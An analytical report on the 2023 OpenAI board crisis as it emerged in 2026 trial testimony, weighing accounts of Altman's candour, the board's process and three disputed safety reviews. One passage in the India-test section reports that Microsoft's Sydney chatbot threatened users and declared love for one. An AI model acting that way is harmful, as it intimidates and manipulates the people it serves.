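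When Eddy asked about GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said he now realised he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed a DSB review of it, although he had thought he knew at the time. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but was "an invitation for further investigation". This was a concession about how he had put the memo together, though he did not take back the charge on its first page.

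### Sutskever's complaint

By November 2023 Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning", because for most of that time he didn't think removal was possible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when departures reduced the board to six members in 2023.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers Sutskever's appearance at the trial on 11 May 2026, when he said that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". According to the report, he also spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. This is hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he described collecting screenshots after the directors asked for them. It is safer to say that he had thought about removing Altman for a year, which he confirmed on both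 occasions.

In a March 2025 article, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #12*, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* traced Sutskever's decision to move against Altman to a conflict over who would run research. She reported that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could set the company's research direction, that OpenAI lost months of work as a result, and that Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman. On this account, Sutskever had a personal grievance as well as a general one. But if he had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, his doubts went back to 2022, before Altman made Pachocki director of research in 2023. The promotion may have strengthened doubts he already had.

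Neither the memo's opening charge nor the row with Pachocki is directly about safety. Sutskever testified under oath at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). This connects the conduct to safety, but only in very general terms.

An article in *The Atlantic*, adapted from the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces long extracts from it. By mid-2023, according to Hao's sources, Sutskever believed that AGI was close and was spending half his time on safety. He talked to colleagues about building a bunker to protect the core scientists before OpenAI released AGI. He had also come to think that Altman was damaging the company's mission by slowing down research and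 "eroding any chance at making sound AI-safety decisions". Hao reports that he told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

On Hao's account, Sutskever was also afraid that Altman was making OpenAI too slow to reach AGI at all. That first worry is easy to overlook because he is often cast as the cautious scientist who wanted to slow a reckless company down. Both worries follow from the conduct the memo describes. If executives hear different things from their chief executive, they will waste months on overlapping research and struggle to decide whether a model is safe to release. The remark about the button fits what Sutskever said at the trial but goes much further, and it comes from Hao's reporting, not his sworn testimony.

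### Murati's complaint

Murati put her criticisms in writing more than a year before the crisis, in a document dated 30 September 2022 that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once because its priorities kept changing. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not have to hear them from others.

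In one passage that Field quotes, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was to make $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how ...". The surrounding complaints are about focus, reporting lines and what users wanted, and none of the passages that Field quotes mentions safety, so the remark about revenue is limited evidence of OpenAI's real priorities.

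Hagey's reporting adds a more serious allegation. Brockman reported to Murati but went round her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When Murati complained about Altman's management, Altman began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and stopped only when she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. The memo's section on retaliation appears to describe this episode. A company might reasonably want someone from human resources present when two executives are in conflict. But if Altman did it to keep Murati from talking to the directors, it bears on the board's ability to oversee him more directly than her other complaints do.

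Jurors saw Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* also quotes her as saying that he had trouble making decisions on "big controversial things". The two habits may be connected, since a manager who avoids unpopular decisions can easily leave each side believing it has won.

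In her deposition, Murati described her criticism as "completely management related" (Peters, 2026), but she also said that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Most people would call that a safety matter. Murati's description still makes sense if she objected to being misled by her boss, whatever the subject. She was also talking about her own job when she used the phrase, and went on to say that she had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her work. Her answer explains why she complained to him, but not what she thought about his fitness to oversee more powerful AI.

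According to Hao's *Atlantic* article, Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Nolan (2025) repeats the quotation in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* but does not name the people who heard it.

People can therefore quote Murati's sworn testimony to argue that the crisis had nothing to do with safety, or Hao's reporting to argue the opposite. The sworn evidence as a whole supports a position between the two. Both executives testified that Altman was dishonest with colleagues, and Murati's example involved a safety process. The blunter statements, that neither of them wanted Altman to lead OpenAI to AGI, are secondhand. Hao interviewed many people and her account is plausible, but private remarks made during a feud may be more sweeping than what the speaker would say after reflection.

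### Murati's change of side

On 16 November 2023 the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They were counting on her to keep the staff calm. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by Reece (2025), the directors felt they couldn't reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence, and while they looked for a permanent chief executive, she was "leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board".

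On Saturday night Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and Murati replied publicly with a blue heart. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Murati and several other executives wanted the board to resign as part of a deal for his return.

From early Sunday evening until Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which became exhibits at the trial. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked her whether things were going well or badly. Her reply, "Sam this is very bad", became an internet joke in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that she hoped Microsoft's Satya Nadella could "help undo this". Later that morning she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. She added that Sutskever had signed "our petition", meaning the employees'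 letter, on which Murati's signature was the first.

Murati has given two reasons for acting as she did. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

She returned to the second reason on 4 June 2026, at a Bloomberg event in San Francisco. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called it her first major media appearance since leaving the company. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), gives her remarks in more detail. She said that once she realised how much damage the directors' decision could do, she felt she had to move fast, and that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't. She also said that however chaotic it looked from outside, she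 always knew she needed to provide continuity and stability and get people back to work.

Toner remembers Murati as much less sure of herself. She testified that Murati didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and didn't see that she was the person best placed to do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably passive" and said she showed no interest in telling her staff how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

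The directors gave Murati some cause for complaint. In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, they asked her to take over without telling even her why they had fired Altman. But that can't fully explain why she worked to bring him back. Much of the evidence against him had come from her, and by the small hours of Monday, as she told Altman in a text, the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She still went on working for his return.

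Her fear that the company would collapse fits the messages better. She asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). When Altman asked whether it was time to send the employees' letter, she answered that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want his "hand on agi". She was describing the directors' view, not her own, but she wrote this during the crisis, long before anyone was preparing for a trial. It suggests that she had heard them talk about AGI as well as Altman's management.

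In sworn testimony, Sutskever says that he and Murati discussed removing Altman for a long time, and Murati says she wanted him to stay. Both could be true, though the two accounts fit together awkwardly. A person can spend months discussing whether her boss should go and still hope that he will change, and Murati's 2022 document asked Altman to manage differently rather than to leave. If so, either the directors badly misjudged what their most important source wanted, or she let them misjudge it.

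### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever held out a little longer, but he disagreed with the other directors almost at once over a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled the discussions taking place on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, after the dismissal. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors being a lot more supportive. The proposal failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

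On Sunday night Sutskever was still telling employees that Altman would not return. The Information reported that dozens of them then announced they were quitting. On Monday he signed the letter calling on the board, himself included, to resign, and he later voted to reinstate Altman.

Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey wrote that he had expected employees to cheer at the news, but he corrected this in his deposition, saying that he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way". He also didn't accept, that November, Toner's argument that the mission might justify destroying the company. Hao writes that his resolve began to weaken as soon as he saw that the company might fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. He denied under oath that he had been worried about losing his OpenAI shares.

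Neither executive has said the complaints against Altman were wrong. Murati stood by hers in her deposition, and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had described a consistent pattern of lying. They changed sides because of what they thought would happen to OpenAI without Altman, so their reversal is poor evidence that they had come to trust him.

Sutskever and Murati had both reportedly said that Altman should not lead OpenAI to AGI, yet they helped to reinstate him, which makes those remarks harder to interpret. Perhaps they had meant less than Hao's quotations suggest. They may also have had no better option by Monday, when Microsoft was offering to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. If the directors had held firm, he might have kept building the same technology with many of the same people and no nonprofit board above him. Murati was in touch with Nadella and Scott and would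 have understood this. Sutskever testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan.

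## The defence of Altman and the criticism of the board

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever, and rejected the charge of dishonesty that four former colleagues had made under oath. His defenders also have an argument that doesn't rest on his word, which is that inexperienced directors removed him without hearing his side, nearly wrecked the company, and may have had undisclosed motives. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sutskever, who voted with those directors, and from Toner, who was one of them.

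### Altman's testimony

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." California Insider also quotes him as saying he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", but "that was never my intent". This is a claim about his state of mind, so it is hard to refute. Several of the directors' complaints are about things he failed to mention, which a busy chief executive can do without meaning to deceive anyone.

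Altman also described the call on which he lost his job. According to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom, he said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it". They told him it was too late to stop. Karen Hao's book has a gentler version, retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). In that version, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel for the Formula 1 race, and when Sutskever gave him the news, he asked how he could help. Altman may well have both offered to help and objected to the way the board announced its decision.

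Altman doubted that a lack of candour was "the full reason" for his dismissal, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). "They asked me to come back the next morning," he added. That request is odd if the directors really thought they couldn't believe him, but senior staff had begun to resign by then, so the directors may simply have been trying to hold the company together. On Sunday they hired Emmett Shear instead, which suggests they hadn't changed their minds about Altman.

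Altman gave short answers under cross-examination. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, he denied telling lies to advance his business interests, though he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not told the truth. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said he didn't think he had. Molo then asked whether those people thought he had, and he said he couldn't answer for other people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

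Altman's specific answers were mostly about money. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he explained why he had held the Startup Fund in his own name, said that he recused himself from deals where he had a conflict, and confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. He said that he wasn't aware of what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had said in their testimony, but that he disagreed with it. Jurors had watched the two former directors' depositions only days before, and the press had covered them widely, so it is surprising that the main defendant didn't know what was in them. Daily Journal and The Mendocino Voice both covered the cross-examination in detail, but neither reports an answer from him about the safety reviews or about what he told Sutskever of McCauley's views.

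Molo is partly responsible for that gap. He spent much of his time reading out the names of people who had called Altman a liar, when he could have taken Altman through one incident and asked what he had said to whom. After more than ten minutes of this, Lopatto wrote, the judge wanted Molo to move on. But OpenAI's lawyer had questioned Altman first and could have asked him to explain each episode. In the courtroom reports, the Startup Fund is the only one of the directors' complaints that Altman explained at any length.

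### The criticism of the board's process

Toner conceded in her testimony that the directors reached their decision without giving either Altman or Brockman a chance to tell his side and without looking at either man's personnel file (Field and Lopatto, 2026). They also sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

Sutskever was harsher. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him to assess the process that led to Altman's removal, he said it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Eddy also tried to show that Toner and McCauley were remote from the company. Sutskever said he had not dealt with either of them often in 2023, that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and that Toner had lived in Washington at least part of the time. He thought both had "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations but found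 it hard to say how much.

Sutskever's criticism is credible because he wanted the same result as the other directors, but it also applies to him. He sat on the same board, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and wrote the longest document in the case against Altman. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that at the trial he called the attempt a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate throw. If he thought the odds were that poor, he had more reason to ask what the board would do if the staff objected.

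The directors kept their plan from Altman before the vote because Sutskever feared that he would talk or manoeuvre his way out. Toner had grounds for the same fear after the attempt to remove her a few weeks earlier. A request for personnel files might also have alerted him. This reason for secrecy no longer applied once they had removed him, yet the directors still wouldn't explain themselves to the people whose help they needed.

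Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that removing a chief executive is a big decision and that he asked the directors for specifics. According to Courthouse News, he could not get clear answers and thought there might have been some "jealousies" involved. He called the affair "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". Nadella was protecting a very large investment and had reason to prefer Altman, but he saw for himself that the directors had removed the head of Microsoft's most important AI partner and would not say why.

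The directors could have put Altman on leave and hired outside lawyers to question him and the people named in the Sutskever memo. OpenAI commissioned much the same inquiry three weeks later, when Altman was already running the company again. A suspension might have set off the same revolt, but the directors could at least have told employees that an investigation was under way and that Altman would get to respond. They would also have learned early which of their complaints he could explain. He might have cleared up the secondhand story about Y Combinator in a few minutes, for example, but learning that he couldn't would also have helped them.

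### The suspicion of another agenda

Because the directors stayed silent, others could offer their own explanations. Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote soon afterwards that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors and nearly free tutors. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from advanced AI. On this view, the directors removed a successful chief executive because their ideology made them afraid of what he was building.

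Eddy suggested a narrower motive when she questioned Sutskever. She asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection and confirmed the marriage. Together with Toner's paper, which had compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, these links could raise the suspicion that Toner favoured a competitor.

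Toner's views are weak evidence about the dismissal, because she had one vote and the motion needed four. Of the others who voted for it, D'Angelo had a company that was an OpenAI customer, and Sutskever disliked Toner's paper and wanted nothing to do with Anthropic, as his reaction to the merger proposal showed. The directors' stated complaint also doesn't depend on effective altruism, since a board that cared only about profit would still want a chief executive who told it the truth.

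### The merger talks with Anthropic

The better evidence that the directors had another agenda is that they discussed a merger with Anthropic within two days of removing Altman. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI.

Sutskever described two calls. On the first, Toner told the other directors about the proposal. On the second, the board spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever couldn't say what the obstacles were, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He recalled that none of the other directors opposed the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

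Toner disputed this after the deposition became public, posting that "this part is false". She said she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes the post but also says that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. That overstates his testimony, in which he said he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

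In her deposition, Toner agreed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of press coverage, adds that the call took place late at night, while OpenAI's entire executive team was threatening to resign and Murati had become unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive. On Toner's account, the directors looked to a rival because they were short of people who could run OpenAI.

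The two witnesses may conflict partly because they use the word "supportive" differently. A director who is willing to hear a proposal out could easily look like a supporter to a colleague who hates it. The witnesses' dispute over who first contacted whom is factual, and neither has named anyone else who might have set up the call. Phone records or messages from that weekend would probably settle it.

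Whoever arranged the talks, both witnesses place them after the dismissal, which counts against the theory that the directors dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. Directors who had planned a merger would presumably have found out about the practical obstacles in advance and made sure that Sutskever, whose vote they needed, didn't object. Eddy asked Sutskever whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November, and he said he had come across speculation but nothing definitive.

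The episode is more damaging as a criticism of the directors' judgment. While trying to calm employees who had just lost a popular leader, they considered putting those employees under the head of a competing laboratory. If the proposal had leaked that weekend, it would have confirmed the staff's worst suspicions. Microsoft, whose money and computers OpenAI depended on, also seems unlikely to have gone along with a deal it had no part in.

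### The remark about destroying the company

According to Sutskever, the executive team told the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner bluntly replied that it would be consistent.

This must have sounded fanatical to people whose jobs and savings were in the company. It has since become the most quoted evidence that the directors didn't care what happened to OpenAI. Toner described her aims differently in a December 2023 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reported by Fortune. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI," she said, and to make it better able to achieve its mission. She said OpenAI was a very unusual organisation in which the mission came first. She also called the pressure on her to bring Altman back, including the lawyer's warning about her fiduciary duties, an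 "intimidation tactic".

In that setting, the remark reads as a reply to a threat. The executives were arguing that the board had to reverse its decision or the company would not survive. If the directors had accepted that the mission always required OpenAI's survival, they would have kept the formal power to remove a chief executive but could not have used it against one whom the staff would follow out of the company.

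The principle doesn't settle what the directors should have done that weekend. Closing a dangerous laboratory might serve the mission if its work stopped, but in November 2023 much of OpenAI's work would have moved to Microsoft. Toner later seemed to accept this. In testimony quoted by California Insider, she said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She had been willing to see the company fail, but was less willing to see its work continue at Microsoft without a board like hers.

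### The employees' letter

The strongest point in Altman's favour is that nearly 97 percent of OpenAI's employees signed the letter threatening to leave. Few chief executives could count on such support. Many of the signers had worked with Altman for years, while the independent directors saw him mainly at meetings. At least some of the employees' loyalty probably reflected a good opinion of him.

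The letter is less useful as evidence about Altman's honesty. Nearly all the signers knew only the one sentence the board had published. They had not seen the Sutskever memo and had no way of knowing whether Altman had told the directors the truth about the Startup Fund or a safety review. They had also been hearing Altman's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup".

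Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had announced that it would employ everyone at OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) noted in its report on Nadella's testimony, so the signers were not giving up their salaries. Toner said that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and strengthened Altman's position in demanding his job back. Refusing was riskier, since employees had a sale of their shares coming up and stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed before it went through. That doesn't prove that any particular person signed for the money, but it gave even employees who were indifferent to Altman a reason to want him back.

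Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy and on preparing for AGI, described another motive when Musk's side called her to testify. She had understood at the time that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for Altman to return, as Sarkari Forms quotes her. An employee could reason this way without taking a view on whether Altman had misled his board. Campbell herself was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Sutskever similarly told the jury that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

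Campbell and Sutskever provide evidence about two signers at most, and hundreds of others have never publicly explained why they signed. Some surely trusted Altman completely, but the letter doesn't distinguish them from colleagues who were worried about their shares, their research or the prospect of working for Microsoft.

It did give Altman the leverage to set terms. He testified that he was at first too angry and hurt to want to return, and that he was tempted by a quieter life doing research at Microsoft. He then decided to go back into what he called "the burning building", provided that the old board left. He wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice. It was reasonable to want stability after the preceding five days. But the directors' central complaint was that he resisted oversight, and his helping to choose a board for its willingness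 to work with him is some evidence that they were right.

Microsoft also had a say. Wang reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to steady OpenAI. He acknowledged internal messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. By Lopatto's count, Microsoft put forward 14 names, and only Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined the board, some months later. Nadella called the names suggestions, and the result suggests that he could block a candidate more easily than install one.

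### Whether the board acted well and whether it was right

Altman's defenders often treat the board's failure as a rebuttal of its complaints. Altman came close to doing so himself when he told jurors that the dismissal rested on misunderstandings and that the directors had handled it terribly. Even if they did handle it terribly, it may not have rested on misunderstandings. Neither Nadella nor the employees who signed the letter had any way of knowing whether Altman had told McCauley's colleagues the truth about her opinion of Toner.

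The directors never put their complaints to Altman, so they couldn't know on 17 November which ones would hold up once he answered them, and they acted with more confidence than their evidence justified. That was a serious fault, because they were using the most drastic power they had. The lack of a hearing matters less to a reader in 2026, who has sworn testimony from Murati and McCauley about things they experienced themselves and knows how Altman later replied.

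Even if the complaints about Altman were accurate, they would not excuse the directors' poor planning. The directors still needed an interim chief executive who wanted the job, a reason they could give the staff, and some idea of what Microsoft would do. According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion does not settle whether he misled the board, because a board can be free to keep a chief executive who has misled it.

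## Three disputed safety reviews

Toner complained in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, but she did not name a model or a date. The details that have come out since concern three episodes between winter 2022 and autumn 2023, all involving GPT-4 or a later version of it. Altman reportedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three new features when it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and the directors found out from an employee. Altman also told Murati that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a DSB review of GPT-4 Turbo, but this did not match what the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, told her.

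Two of the three complaints are about whether Altman told the truth about a safety review, and GPT-4 Turbo apparently got one. Only the Indian test comes close to a review that Altman skipped, and Microsoft was the company that went ahead with that test.

Public knowledge of the first two episodes comes mostly from Keach Hagey's account in *The Wall Street Journal*, published in March 2025, shortly before her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. McCauley has since given it some support under oath. She accepted three safety reviews as reasons for the dismissal, almost certainly the three that Hagey describes. But she was mostly agreeing to a lawyer's list, so her testimony is better evidence of what the directors believed in 2023 than of how each incident happened.

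### Microsoft's part in the reviews

Witnesses at the trial described the DSB as OpenAI's own, but Hagey's account describes it as shared with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her reporting published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to OpenAI's "joint safety committee with Microsoft", and thezvi calls it the joint safety board.

The "joint safety board" and "the DSB" must be the same group. In thezvi's summary, the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model had to go through the joint safety board, and the Sutskever memo covers the same argument in a section with "the DSB" in its title. So the DSB was probably less internal to OpenAI than the trial coverage suggests, and Microsoft could hardly claim not to know its rules.

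The episodes also give some evidence of how much authority the DSB had, which OpenAI's official statements leave unclear. Hagey's sources treated a test without the DSB's approval as a breach, and people at OpenAI argued about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through it. They wouldn't have needed a lawyer's opinion on that if reviews had always been voluntary or had clearly been required for every release. It seems that some releases needed the DSB's approval and that managers could at least dispute which ones.

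OpenAI's later arrangements don't help settle this. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited a May 2024 update in which OpenAI said that a different group, its Safety Advisory Group, reviews reports on models' capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment. A group that makes recommendations may have less power than one that must approve a release, and the update came half a year after the crisis.

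### Three features and one approval

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The conversation almost certainly took place at the end of that year, because the directors had seen a demonstration of the model in the summer. That puts it close to the launch of ChatGPT, which Altman hadn't told them about.

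According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman "explicitly claimed" all three approvals. That rules out the defence that the directors misread a vague statement. The two summaries don't identify the features, explain why they were controversial, or describe how Toner discovered the truth. She may have seen the DSB's paperwork, or someone who knew may have told her. The paperwork would be much better evidence.

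Toner made her general accusation ten months before Hagey's article appeared, so she did not get it from Hagey. Toner is the person who found out about the approvals, so Hagey's information about them probably came from her, directly or through someone else. McCauley could have heard Altman's statement herself, since he made it to the board, but she most likely learned about the missing approvals from Toner. All three have made the allegation in some form, and they may all be relying on a single check.

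Documents could settle much of this. A body that approves features presumably keeps records of its approvals, and the directors probably kept minutes or emails of what Altman told them. If both exist, comparing them would not take long.

The complaint is that for a time the directors believed a safety check was complete when it wasn't. Even if the allegation is accurate, it does not show that anyone released a feature without a review. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until 14 March 2023, so the DSB had weeks or months to consider the other two features. It may have approved them later, or OpenAI may have dropped or changed them. Neither summary of Hagey's reporting suggests that the two features reached the public unreviewed.

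That could still have done harm. Directors who hear that a controversial feature is awaiting approval may ask what the problem is, but they will probably move on if they hear that the DSB has approved it. The directors most needed accurate answers about these features because they were controversial.

It is much harder to say whether Altman knew he was wrong. A colleague may have given him a bad summary. He may have mistaken a favourable discussion for an approval, or assumed that one approval covered all three items in a package. Busy executives make such mistakes, and knowingly making a false claim would have been risky because any director who asked for the paperwork could have exposed it. But the directors had not been in the habit of asking, and Toner later said she was used to the board not knowing much.

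The published accounts don't cover whether Toner raised the discrepancy with Altman or, if she did, how he responded. His response would help show whether he had made an honest mistake about the safety approvals. A chief executive who had would be expected to correct it in front of the whole board and find out how it had happened.

### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India while it was building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. The exact date is unclear, but the test must have taken place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and probably before Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public that February. thezvi identifies the version tested as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the Bing chatbot. Business Today (2025) describes the test as the first use of the model outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

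The DSB had not approved the test. Windows Central, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that one of the independent directors learned of the breach from an employee after a board meeting, rather than from Altman, who had been at the meeting.

Karen Hao's reporting for *The Atlantic* gives the story some separate support. According to extracts on Slashdot, the directors had discovered before dismissing Altman that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", including a breach of the DSB's protocols. The extracts don't mention India, but no other known episode fits the description as well. Hao and Hagey interviewed people separately, though they may have spoken to some of the same sources.

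Accounts differ on Altman's part in the test. thezvi writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to launch it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to tell the board about it. The difference matters because if he knew in advance and let Microsoft go ahead, he shares responsibility for the breach as well as for not disclosing it, whereas if Microsoft acted alone and he found out later, he is at fault only for not disclosing it.

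A third possibility is that he did not yet know when the board met. That would clear him of concealment, but it would be odd, since an ordinary employee knew enough to raise the matter with a director. News of a safety breach by OpenAI's most important partner would have reached the staff before it reached the chief executive. Messages between OpenAI and Microsoft from the weeks around the test would show which version is right.

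thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, which is fairly detailed, includes no reply from Microsoft or OpenAI. Nor does it say whether the DSB examined the Indian version afterwards, or whether anyone at either company faced consequences.

thezvi argues that the test was "not a trivial oversight", because text about Sydney later entered the data used to train other AI models and so may have affected all of them permanently. In February 2023 the chatbot became notorious for threatening some users and declaring its love for one, and the many articles about it are now part of the web text that AI companies train on. But those conversations took place after the wider launch. Anyone who blames them on the Indian test has to assume that a proper review beforehand would have caught the problem and that Microsoft would then have changed its plans. That is possible, since such reviews are meant to catch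 problems, but it is a guess.

There is reason to take the breach seriously even if that guess is wrong. A search chatbot tested in one country in 2022 was unlikely to do great damage. But the DSB was new, and its approval would mean less in future if OpenAI's largest partner could run a test without it and nobody told the directors.

On 7 May 2026, Molo asked David Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's side had hired, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's safety review, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer said. His answer was conditional, and he had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman knew. But he was right to focus on the withholding, because the directors could do nothing about a breach they hadn't heard of. If they had known,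 they might have complained to Microsoft or asked Altman how he meant to prevent another one.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's opinion

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. It was a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Before the announcement, Altman and Murati discussed whether the model needed to go through the DSB.

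Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, gives the fullest report of Murati's sworn testimony about it. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

She had checked with Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and has since become chief strategy officer. She testified that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing". As a precaution, she had the DSB review the model.

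The evidence for this episode is better than for either of the earlier ones. Murati heard Altman's statement herself, spoke to the person he was supposedly relying on, and described both conversations under penalty of perjury. Her account also doesn't depend on a later change of heart about Altman, because in autumn 2023 the Sutskever memo already contained screenshots from her about the same dispute. These may be the screenshots that McCauley said the directors had seen.

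Even so, people who retell the story tend to make it sharper than Murati did. In Hagey's version, as thezvi summarises it, the head lawyer said that he had not said what Altman claimed. Murati's testimony under oath that the two accounts were "not the same thing" could mean that Altman invented an opinion for Kwon, or that Kwon gave a qualified answer and Altman left out the qualification. For example, a lawyer might say that the rules probably don't require a review but that it would be wise to hold one, and an impatient chief executive might report only the first half. That would still have misled Murati, but it is less serious than making up legal advice. Murati's "No" shows that she thought the statement was untrue, but not whether Altman invented the advice or left part of it out.

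Kwon's job title may matter too. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about this part of his memo and whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time. Sutskever couldn't remember. If someone else was running the legal department by then, Altman could have got his answer from that person, and Murati would have checked it with the wrong one. The memo makes this less likely, because in its heading Sutskever accused Altman of lying about "Jason's Opinion", so Murati had evidently told him that the opinion was Kwon's. But Peters says Altman's claim was about the legal department, and Eddy must have had some reason for asking.

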